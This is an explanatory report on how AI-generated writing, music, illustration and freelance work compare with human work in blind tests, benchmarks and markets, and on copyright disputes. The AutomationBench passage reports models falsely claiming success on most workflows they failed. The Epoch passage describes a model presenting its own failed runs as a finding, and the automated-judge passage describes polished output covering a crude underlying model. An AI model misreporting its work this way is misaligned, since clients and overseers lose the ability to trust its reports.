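*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human writers with AI models at literary imitation. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, further training a separate copy on each one's complete works.

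The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human excerpts with machine ones. They chose the excerpt closer to the author's style and the one that was better written, and no writer judged their own work. The paper gives the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the odds ratio works out at

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2,$$

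so the experts' odds ratio of 8.16 for style means that they chose the AI excerpt about 74 percent of the time. The table converts all the results in this way.

| Readers | AI method | AI excerpt closer in style | AI excerpt better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Instructions only | 29% | 27% |
| General readers | Instructions only | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% |
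| General readers | Fine-tuned on the author | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that the trained writers disliked, particularly clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, recognised 97 percent of the excerpts that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. The more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt from a model without fine-tuning, the less the trained writers liked it, but general readers didn't mind.

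General readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts was 0.12, compared with 0.67 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 70 percent in the table is therefore an average over very different tastes. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons both groups gave. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

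The same paper also reports that human writers won 82.7 percent of the experts' votes before fine-tuning and the machine won 62 percent afterwards. These figures show the same reversal, though the votes seem to have been counted differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which excerpts a machine had written. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

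The contest favoured the models in one respect, because the writers were imitating another author and the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything that author had published. It didn't test whether a model can write a story as good as these writers' own, or sustain a coherent plot for 300 pages. But all the models date from 2024, so the 27 percent in the first row is now mostly of historical interest. The fine-tuned result matters more, because even 2024 models could beat promising young professionals at a page of prose, in the professionals' own opinion. *The AI Fiction Paradox*, a 2026 essay on machine-written stories, cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery with a similar result for poems. According to the study's title, people could not distinguish AI poems from human ones and rated them more favourably.

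### Songs

In the best-known listening test, by the polling firm Ipsos and the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks. Two were AI-generated and one was real, according to The Independent. Deezer (2025) announced that 97 percent of the listeners had failed to determine whether the tracks were fully AI-generated.

The 97 percent failure rate is higher than guessing would produce, although Deezer presented it as evidence that people can't tell the difference. Someone who picks one of three songs at random as the human one fails 67 percent of the time, and someone who labels each song by tossing a coin makes at least one mistake 87.5 percent of the time. The higher rate suggests either that something about these tracks misled listeners or that Ipsos counted "don't know" as a failure. The survey is good evidence that some generated songs pass for human ones,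 but it is poor evidence about generated songs in general, because with only three tracks, one convincing fake or one odd-sounding human song could produce the whole result.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) took songs that ordinary users had made with Suno, a commercial music generator, and asked listeners to pick the AI song from a pair. They randomised whether the two songs were similar. Listeners told them apart more reliably when the songs were similar, and mostly cited vocals and technical faults to explain their choices. A matched human song probably makes such faults easier to hear. People listening to a café's playlist have no matched song for comparison, so generated music should pass as human more easily there than in this experiment.

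*Melody or Machine*, a 2025 paper on detecting synthetic music, reports results from a public website where visitors compared songs blind. The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and some songs from the generators Riffusion and Udio ranked above human ones for how real they sounded. Suno's songs in the researchers' new collection scored 1,014, against 902 for Suno's songs in an existing benchmark. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 112 points means that the higher-rated songs would win about 66 percent of the time:

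$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-112/400}} \approx 0.66.$$

All three tests mainly measure whether a song sounds human. A listener may think a song sounds human and still not want to hear it again, so these results are weaker evidence of quality than readers' choices between two pieces of prose.

### Illustrators with a generator

One good blind experiment on illustration compared artists working with and without a generator, instead of testing the generator alone. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues recruited 219 professional and student artists in August and September 2024. Each artist made two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per picture and cash prizes for the best. All of them worked without AI on the first picture. On the second, 168 could use Tiamat, a Chinese image generator, while the other 51, chosen at random, again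 worked without AI.

The researchers recorded the artists at work and took a snapshot every 15 minutes. At least five experts scored each image from 0 to 100 without knowing who had made it or how. Artists using the generator averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took them an hour to reach by hand. Their work with the generator improved slowly after those first 15 minutes. By 90 minutes the advantage was no longer statistically significant, and artists who worked for the full 150 minutes did about equally well with and without AI.

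Many artists therefore stopped early. Access to the generator cut the average time by 24 minutes relative to the change in the control group, and a cluster of artists now finished at around an hour, when further work added little. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36 percent of the artists produced a worse picture with AI than without it. Most of them had spent less time on the AI picture, which the researchers attribute to lower motivation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because roughly half the artists would do worse on their second picture by chance if the generator had no effect. The time saving is much clearer. The generator also made drawing skill matter less. In the control group, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of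 0.43. Among those who used AI, the correlation was only 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

This fits Autor and Thompson's account, in which more people can compete for a job when a machine does the skilled part. It also suggests that buyers who need less than the best work would switch first. A newsletter editor who is satisfied with 53 points can have the picture in a quarter of the time, but the 2024 tool offered no measurable gain to an art director who wants the best picture an illustrator can make in two and a half hours.

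### Whether the works resemble one another

Blind comparisons can't easily show how much generated works resemble one another, because a judge sees only one pair at a time. A reader might prefer the generated story in every pair and still be bored by the tenth if all ten have the same plot.

Pangram's success is indirect evidence that this happens with prose. It recognised 97 percent of the unrefined excerpts, though three companies' models had written them in imitation of 50 different authors, so the excerpts must have had a good deal in common. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite three earlier studies in which using generative AI for creative work made the results less varied as a whole. *The AI Fiction Paradox* cites two more, which report a lack of variety in the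 plots of generated stories and a preference for stability over change in stories by a GPT-4o model.

Chen and colleagues, however, concluded that their illustrators' pictures stayed as varied as before. Their wording is muddled, since similarity that "does not decline" could still have risen, but they clearly mean that variety survived. If it did, one possible reason is that each artist brought an idea to the generator and then chose and reworked what came out. Fine-tuning a model on a single author may help in a similar way by bringing in a distinctive voice from outside, although that voice belongs to somebody else.

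Similarity among generated works matters most to a magazine that publishes fifty stories a year, or to a brand that hires a designer specifically to look different from its competitors.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can do a freelancer's whole job. It uses 240 past projects in 23 fields, bought from experienced freelancers on Upwork, with a few from elsewhere. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished version. The projects took people 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

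Three evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good. They have up to 20 minutes per project and took about 11 on average in the original tests. Mazeika and colleagues had found that detailed checklists didn't work well for design, because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

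Evaluators reportedly agreed 94.4 percent of the time. But two evaluators who each accepted a random 3 percent of projects would agree about as often, because both would reject nearly everything. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline cases, which become more common as models improve.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 of 240, or 15.8 percent. Its initial rate was 16.1 percent, based on the 218 projects evaluators had judged before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

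| Model | Projects accepted |
|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

These scores come from the July 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The leaderboard gives no margin of error, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 21 percent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

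Part of the rise came from a better test. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the models at first had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Human freelancers have all of these advantages, so the later figures are fairer, but they don't show how much of the sixfold rise came from improvements in the models.

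The failures in the 2025 tests were often basic. Evaluators judged 46 percent of deliverables to be of poor quality and 36 percent incomplete, and 18 percent contained corrupt or unusable files. One model delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Newer models fail in subtler ways. Asked to redraw a client's engagement ring with a different stone, Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but gave it crude, rounded prongs that a jeweller would not accept.

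Most of the early successes were creative. Models made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed logos and advertisements. They also wrote reports and programmed interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues don't give success rates by field, so we can't tell from these successes whether creative work is automated first. The index contains a lot of design, video and audio work and no back-end programming, because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the results. Most successes on such a test would be creative even if models were equally good at everything.

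### Why longer jobs weren't harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken professionals, and found that models succeeded about as often on the long projects as on the short ones, or slightly more often. In programming, by contrast, the time a task takes a person is a fairly good guide to how hard it is for a model.

Much of a freelancer's time is spent on work that is slow for people but quick for machines. A digital painting may take an artist hours because every leaf needs its own brushstrokes, but a generator finishes it in minutes. Other tasks are quick for people, but current models do them badly. For example, a skilled musician can write down a tune quickly, and a tester can soon tell whether a real-time game is fun. One project in the index, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations, took 60 hours. Brand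 and Burnham think that the long multimedia projects mainly involve many fiddly details, and suspect that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project.

This is bad news for freelancers who bill by the hour for careful execution, because the length of a job doesn't protect them. In 2025, though, the six projects that Manus completed were worth \$1,720 in total, or about \$290 each, less than half the average price. With so few projects, the difference may be due to chance.

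### Why automated judges were too generous

The Center for AI Safety calibrated its automated judge on four older models so that it accepted about as much of their work as people did, roughly 3 percent. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8 percent and people accepted 8.3 percent.

In one project, a client wanted plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. The judge is unlikely to catch this because it is as poor at operating 3D software as GPT-5.5 is. A standard set on older work, much of which was obviously bad, was also little use for catching faults in work that looks polished.

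The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress even though clients can't rely on it.

### One employer's own tasks

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 of their everyday tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research reports and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

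Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. On a research task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22 percent of its runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

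In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. This supports the view that checkable work is automated first. Models can also do some graphic design tasks but not others. Epoch had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 made an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step. The test keeps only tasks that models can't yet do, so its results will tend to look discouraging however many tasks are removed.

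*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on eleven tasks at Epoch, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The sample is small and comes from one organization, and the graders were staff whose jobs the models might take. Still, few other tests use models this recent.

### Office work for comparison

These results put creative work ahead only if models do worse on office tasks. The broadest comparison is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, much as they do on the Remote Labor Index. In one task, a sales manager for a medical equipment firm prepares a quotation from a price list. In another, a government service representative answers a question about a savings plan.

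| Test | Work | Human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | 15.8% accepted, July 2026 |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% as good or better, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | about 2 hours | 75.5%, September 2026 |

Brand and Burnham reported that in February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro did at least as well as the professional in 74 percent of GDPval comparisons. GPT-5.2 without the Pro version's extra computation successfully completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. The score for APEX-Agents, a test from the recruitment company Mercor, comes from the company's *APEX Benchmarks*. That score is for a newer version of the test than the one on which the best model had scored 30 percent in February, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

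The comparison between office tasks and freelance projects shows that generative models are better at text than at multimedia, but it is only weak evidence that they are better at routine work than at creative work. The office tasks are shorter, and nearly all of them end in text or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects end in video, 3D models or other formats that generative models handle badly, and the models can use only design programs that run on Linux, which excludes Photoshop. In prose, which is also creative work, fine-tuned models from 2024 already beat trained writers at page-length pieces.

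Unlike most office work, each GDPval task also comes with everything the worker needs. Most of the tasks are professional, not clerical. For routine computer work, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. It reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is a harsher test of clerical work. A model must complete a whole workflow across several programs, and a single error counts as failure. Scores are low. In one analysis, Anthropic's Opus reported success in 72 percent of the cases where it had failed, GPT-5.4 in 84 percent and Google's Gemini in 91 percent. These models are no longer the newest, and Zapier, which sells software for linking office programs, benefits if customers think they need more than a model. But false reports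 of success are a serious problem for clerical work because a client can see that a drawing looks childish, while nobody may notice for months that a customer's new address is missing from the billing system.

### The best of twelve, or ten out of ten

A buyer who needs one picture can generate many and keep the best. If one attempt in five is usable, the chance of getting at least one usable picture from twelve attempts is $1-0.8^{12}$, or 93 percent. Commissioned work has to meet every requirement. If there are ten requirements and a model meets each with probability $q$, independently of the others, the client accepts the work with probability $q^{10}$.

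| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

This explains how a model can satisfy 65 percent of Epoch's requirements without completing any task to Epoch's standard. It also suggests that acceptance rates can rise quickly after a slow start. On these assumptions, an increase in the success rate on each requirement from 69 to 83 percent would account for the whole rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index, and a further increase to 95 percent would raise acceptance to 60 percent.

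Real faults are not independent, because a generative model that misunderstands the brief will miss several requirements at once. In the failure model, the chance of failure depends on the number of requirements rather than the hours of work, which is consistent with longer projects not failing more often. Sixty hours of animating earbuds may involve fewer separate ways to fail than an afternoon of checking a floor plan against photographs and measurements.

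Judges look more closely at commissioned work than they can in a blind comparison, where they see only its surface. The surface is all that the buyer of a stock picture needs, but a client who commissions a bathroom design needs a plan that a builder can use, and a jeweller has to be able to make a commissioned ring.

Finally, the tests of commissioned work give a model one brief and no chance to ask questions, while many freelancers show the client a draft and revise it. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) shows how much feedback can matter. From a single instruction, Fable 5.2 made a short film from code that Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought was on the level of a human expert working the same way. But when Mollick asked for an engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable 5.2 first built an accurate but joyless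 website with tests. After a complaint, it built a game for small children. It fixed each problem within minutes, but hadn't noticed any of them by itself.

A client as patient as Mollick could probably get acceptable work on many projects that count as failures on the Remote Labor Index, but would be doing some of the art director's job. Creative work and office work both include single tasks, such as making one picture or answering one customer's question, and larger projects, such as producing an advertising campaign or closing a company's accounts at the end of the month. A copywriter who sells single product descriptions may therefore have more in common with a clerk who answers standard emails than with the person who runs the campaign.

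## Whether buyers and audiences accept generated work

A generated song takes work from a musician only if somebody plays it or pays for it instead of the musician's. Generators have vastly increased the supply of songs, pictures and novels, but audiences have no more time than before. The generated share of a market's supply can therefore differ from the generated share of what people use, and the two are easy to confuse.

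Suppose generated works make up a share $s$ of everything on offer, and the average generated work gets $g$ times as much use as the average human one. Generated works then account for this share of use:

$$\frac{gs}{gs + (1-s)}$$

If half of all works are generated and people use each one as much as a human-made work, generated works account for 50 percent of use. If each gets a tenth as much use, they account for 9 percent, and if each gets a fiftieth, they account for 2 percent. Even the share of use overstates displacement when people use generated works in addition to human-made ones.

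### Songs that hardly anyone plays

The gap between supply and use is widest in music. By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). In April 2025 it had estimated about 20,000 a day, or 18 percent of uploads. Yet generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Across its whole catalogue, 8 percent of streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

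Most fraudulent streams come from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If 85 percent of the streams of generated tracks are fraudulent, real listening to them makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Bots can still reduce musicians' income even if no listener has switched to generated music, because streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, as WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, explains. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

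These figures are a poor measure of taste, however. Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its users rarely come across one by accident. The figures also compare new uploads with listening across the whole catalogue, which includes decades of older recordings. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if they worry about the number of generated uploads.

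People who come to Deezer from other services give a better idea of what listeners pick up elsewhere. Of more than 53,000 who joined in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists, Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported. That sounds like wide acceptance, but one track is a low bar. If only one song in 600 were generated, and everyone had a library of 500 songs chosen independently, the share of people with at least one would be

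$$1-\left(\frac{599}{600}\right)^{500} \approx 57\%.$$

In the accompanying survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no generated music in their playlists. If the newcomers are typical, at least 31 percent of users are mistaken. Many would object if they knew, since 41 percent want to filter generated music out. But 61 percent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, down from 66 percent a year earlier. Acceptance also depends on how AI is used. While 54 percent find it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, 45 percent accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

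### A marketplace that admitted generated pictures

Buyers of stock images have been far more willing to accept generated work. In December 2022 a large marketplace began to let artists sell generated images if they labelled them, but kept its markets for branded and news pictures closed to them because of copyright concerns. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used the closed markets as a comparison group. It defined 1,841 markets by search terms, such as "tennis ball" for an open market and "Starbucks" for a closed one. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the closed markets from the change in the open ones, which removes the effect of anything common to both.

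The marketplace charges the same for every image, so generated images couldn't attract buyers with lower prices. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same study.

| Effect of admitting generated images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| New images | +78% | +136% |
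| Total sales | +39% | +82% |

The estimates changed a lot between versions but kept the same direction. In the newer version, output of non-AI images fell by 15 percent and their sales fell by 28 percent. For every 100 images the marketplace would otherwise have sold, it sold 182, of which 72 were non-AI and 110 were generated. Of the 110 generated images, 28 replaced non-AI sales and 82 were additional sales. Generated images made up about 64 percent of new supply and 60 percent of sales, so buyers chose them almost in proportion to their share of supply. These counts and shares are approximate because the percentages behind them are averages over many small markets.

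The study is strong evidence that buyers accept pictures labelled as generated, but slightly weaker evidence about how much human sellers lost. An artist who switches from photographing tennis balls to photographing Starbucks cups lowers the figure for the first group and raises it for the second, which exaggerates the fall. The losses also varied by market. Fewer human sellers left markets for pictures of people, where artists need a release from anyone recognisable, while some small niche markets switched almost entirely to generated images.

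Artists on other sites fared differently. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies a Chinese platform where clients commission art. Established artists there gained orders and revenue after a leaked image model made anime-style pictures cheaper to produce. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators in this group got less attention from viewers and posted less. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next.

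### Three times as many books

Amazon requires authors to tell it about generated text but doesn't tell customers. Its e-book sales therefore show what people buy when nobody tells them how a book was written.

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel also ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 titles. The detector found almost no AI text in books from 2022, but it found some in 30 percent of books from 2023, 45 percent from 2024 and over 60 percent from late 2025.

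Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality mainly by the number of ratings a book received, which is a measure of use. Books with AI text did much worse, though the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Most of the gap arises because inexperienced authors, and authors whose earlier books had few readers, use AI more often. Just over a third of it remains when comparing books by the same author.

More books can benefit readers even if the average book is worse, because a few of the extra ones turn out well. In the study's first version, the fall in quality alone would have cut consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 13 percent, but with nearly twice as many releases, surplus rose by about 5 percent. The May 2026 version put the gain from AI books at about 7 percent in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel have since retitled the paper *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*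 (2026), and they now call the gain modest in its abstract. They also found that authors active before language models have released more books since 2023 and kept their non-AI output stable, though this doesn't show that those authors earn as much as before.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels from 2023 to 2026 and matched the novels to daily sales data from a major publisher. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 percent of titles but 12.1 percent of sales, and on average sold about half as many copies as books with none. Their share of sales rose to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

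In the study's headline comparison, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the sample has no books from before 2023, so titles were bound to accumulate, and older ones usually sell less. A fairer test compares what each book earned within 90 days of release. For books with no AI text, these earnings fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. They rose by 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. This pattern is consistent with generated books taking income from human authors, but with only eight genres, other changes in demand could also have produced it.

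| Market | Are buyers told? | Generated share of supply | Generated share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes | Over 50% of uploads on peak days | 1–3% of streams, many of them fraudulent |
| Stock images | Yes | About 64% of new images | About 60% of sales |
| Self-published novels | No | 20% of titles | 12% of sales |

Labels can't explain these differences, since buyers accepted labelled pictures more readily than unlabelled novels. The intended use probably matters more, because a stock picture only has to suit an article, while a novel has to hold a reader's attention for hours.

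### The same work with a different label

Researchers measure the effect of a label alone by showing everyone the same work and telling only some of them that AI made it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this with creative writing in 16 experiments involving 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosure lowered readers' evaluations by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Humanising the AI, or describing the work as a collaboration, didn't reliably reduce this penalty. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites an experiment with a similar result, in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made.

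Readers may rate a story lower when they know AI wrote it, yet offer just as much to read it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were told that ChatGPT wrote it, and the rest were left to believe that Brown had. Halfway through the story, readers were asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, differences easily explained by chance. Even readers who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same whether they thought Brown or ChatGPT had written the story.

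The result is less decisive than it sounds. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so the drop in ratings would predict an offer about 1.3 cents lower, a difference too small for the experiment to rule out. The readers were also halfway through the story and may have just wanted to know what happened, so the label could still put people off starting one.

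Art buyers seem to care more than readers do about whether AI was involved. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which people valued artwork less if they believed it involved AI. Even a little AI involvement lowered the value disproportionately. Someone who buys a picture may also be buying a connection to the artist, which matters less to a reader who wants to know how a story ends.

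When a book has no label saying whether AI wrote it, readers sometimes guess. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 percent raised the suspicion of AI authorship. Among reviews of books about generative AI, the share was 35 percent. Some reviewers meant that AI had literally written the book and pointed to chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. The book that attracted the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, so buyers who look only at the average rating would miss these suspicions.

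### Work without a visible author

This penalty may hardly matter for most commercial work, because few buyers ask who drew a stock picture. McGurk and Khachaturov expect cheap substitutes to do best where the output is standardised and easy to check, and where buyers will settle for "good enough" and aren't paying for its origin.

The stock-image study supports this. Buyers could see the labels and filter by them, but they still bought generated images nearly in proportion to their number. A rating penalty of about 6 percent is also small compared with the savings. If the price fell by the same percentage, a \$100 picture would lose about \$6 in value, while generating one costs about \$99 less than commissioning it.

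The objection is plausible for background music, but the evidence is indirect. Most people can't reliably recognise a generated song, and many have one in a playlist without realising. Deezer's figures don't cover music played in cafés, shops and corporate videos, where a manager chooses the tracks and nobody checks the credits.

Advertising copy has to satisfy both the company that buys it and the public that reads it. The company may not care who wrote a description of a garden hose, and its customers won't either. But advertising also depends on people trusting the advertiser. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. A brand that sells craftsmanship or sincerity therefore has more to lose than a seller of hoses, especially if customers learn from someone else that it used AI.

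### Copyright, lawsuits and licences

The US Copyright Office protects generated output only if a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Reimers and Waldfogel note that typing a prompt isn't enough, but that a person can gain protection by creatively arranging or modifying the output.

The rule reduces demand for generated work most where the buyer wants exclusive ownership. A toy company needs to stop other firms from selling its characters, and a music publisher earns its income from rights, but a newsletter editor loses nothing if somebody copies the picture at the top of the page. The rule also gives a company a reason to pay an illustrator to redraw a generated sketch, even if the sketch was good enough, because the company can own the illustrator's version.

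In a separate dispute, developers argue that US law allows them to train models on copyrighted works as fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was taken, and the effect on the original's market. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that a flood of competing works might decide such cases, but found no evidence of one in that case. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their book-market figures as that kind of evidence. Either side could cite the stock-image study on market effect, because buyers replaced some human images with generated ones but also bought many more images in total.

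By late 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for \$1.5 billion. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, according to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation" (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

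The record companies Universal, Sony and Warner sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music for a new service, and Warner made deals with both generators the following month. A licence makes a generator safer for a business to use and need not make it expensive. Even a royalty that doubled the 8 cents Google charges for a song would bring the price to only 16 cents. Restrictions on use could matter more than royalties. Universal and Udio planned to keep users' songs inside the new service, which would make the songs useless to advertisers.

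### Avoiding generated work, or hiding it

For a cautious firm, a small legal risk can outweigh a large saving. In a hypothetical example, a generated picture saves \$99, and one in a thousand leads to a dispute that costs \$50,000. The risk costs \$50 per picture on average, so the firm still gains. If one in a hundred leads to a dispute, the average cost rises to \$500, and the firm would do better to hire an illustrator. Such risks help explain why companies pay for stock images that they could generate. Goldberg and Lam think that reputable sourcing and clear copyright are the main things the marketplace sells.

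A less cautious seller can use AI without disclosing it, which avoids the penalty that comes with a label and keeps competitors from knowing that they could legally copy the work. None of the 14,419 novels carried a disclosure of AI use, though the detector found at least some AI text in 37 percent of them. One author who used the name Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is only about 250 copies per book, a poor return if each book took months to write, but it may be worthwhile if a language model can produce one in an afternoon.

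Hiding AI use is riskier for a company with a reputation to protect. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. Deezer's automatic labels also expose AI use, whether or not the person uploading the song chooses to disclose it.

### Resistance in the office

Most of the reasons to avoid generated art don't apply to clerical work. A ledger entry has no audience, hardly anyone cares who typed it, and the company has no need to stop competitors from copying it. The copyright rule does apply to software, but a company can keep its source code secret.

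Generated office work meets a different kind of resistance when somebody has to take responsibility for it. McGurk and Khachaturov call this "accountability labor", citing lawyers, doctors, financial advisers and licensed engineers. Clients pay them partly to answer for their judgment, and regulations often require a licensed person even if AI did much of the work. As in OpenAI's framework, this protects accountants much better than bookkeepers.

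Customer service is the routine job where people are most likely to notice that they are dealing with a machine and to object. Some callers want sympathy, or someone with the authority to make an exception. But the success of IKEA's chatbot suggests that many people with a simple question don't mind if a machine answers it.

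## What freelance marketplaces show

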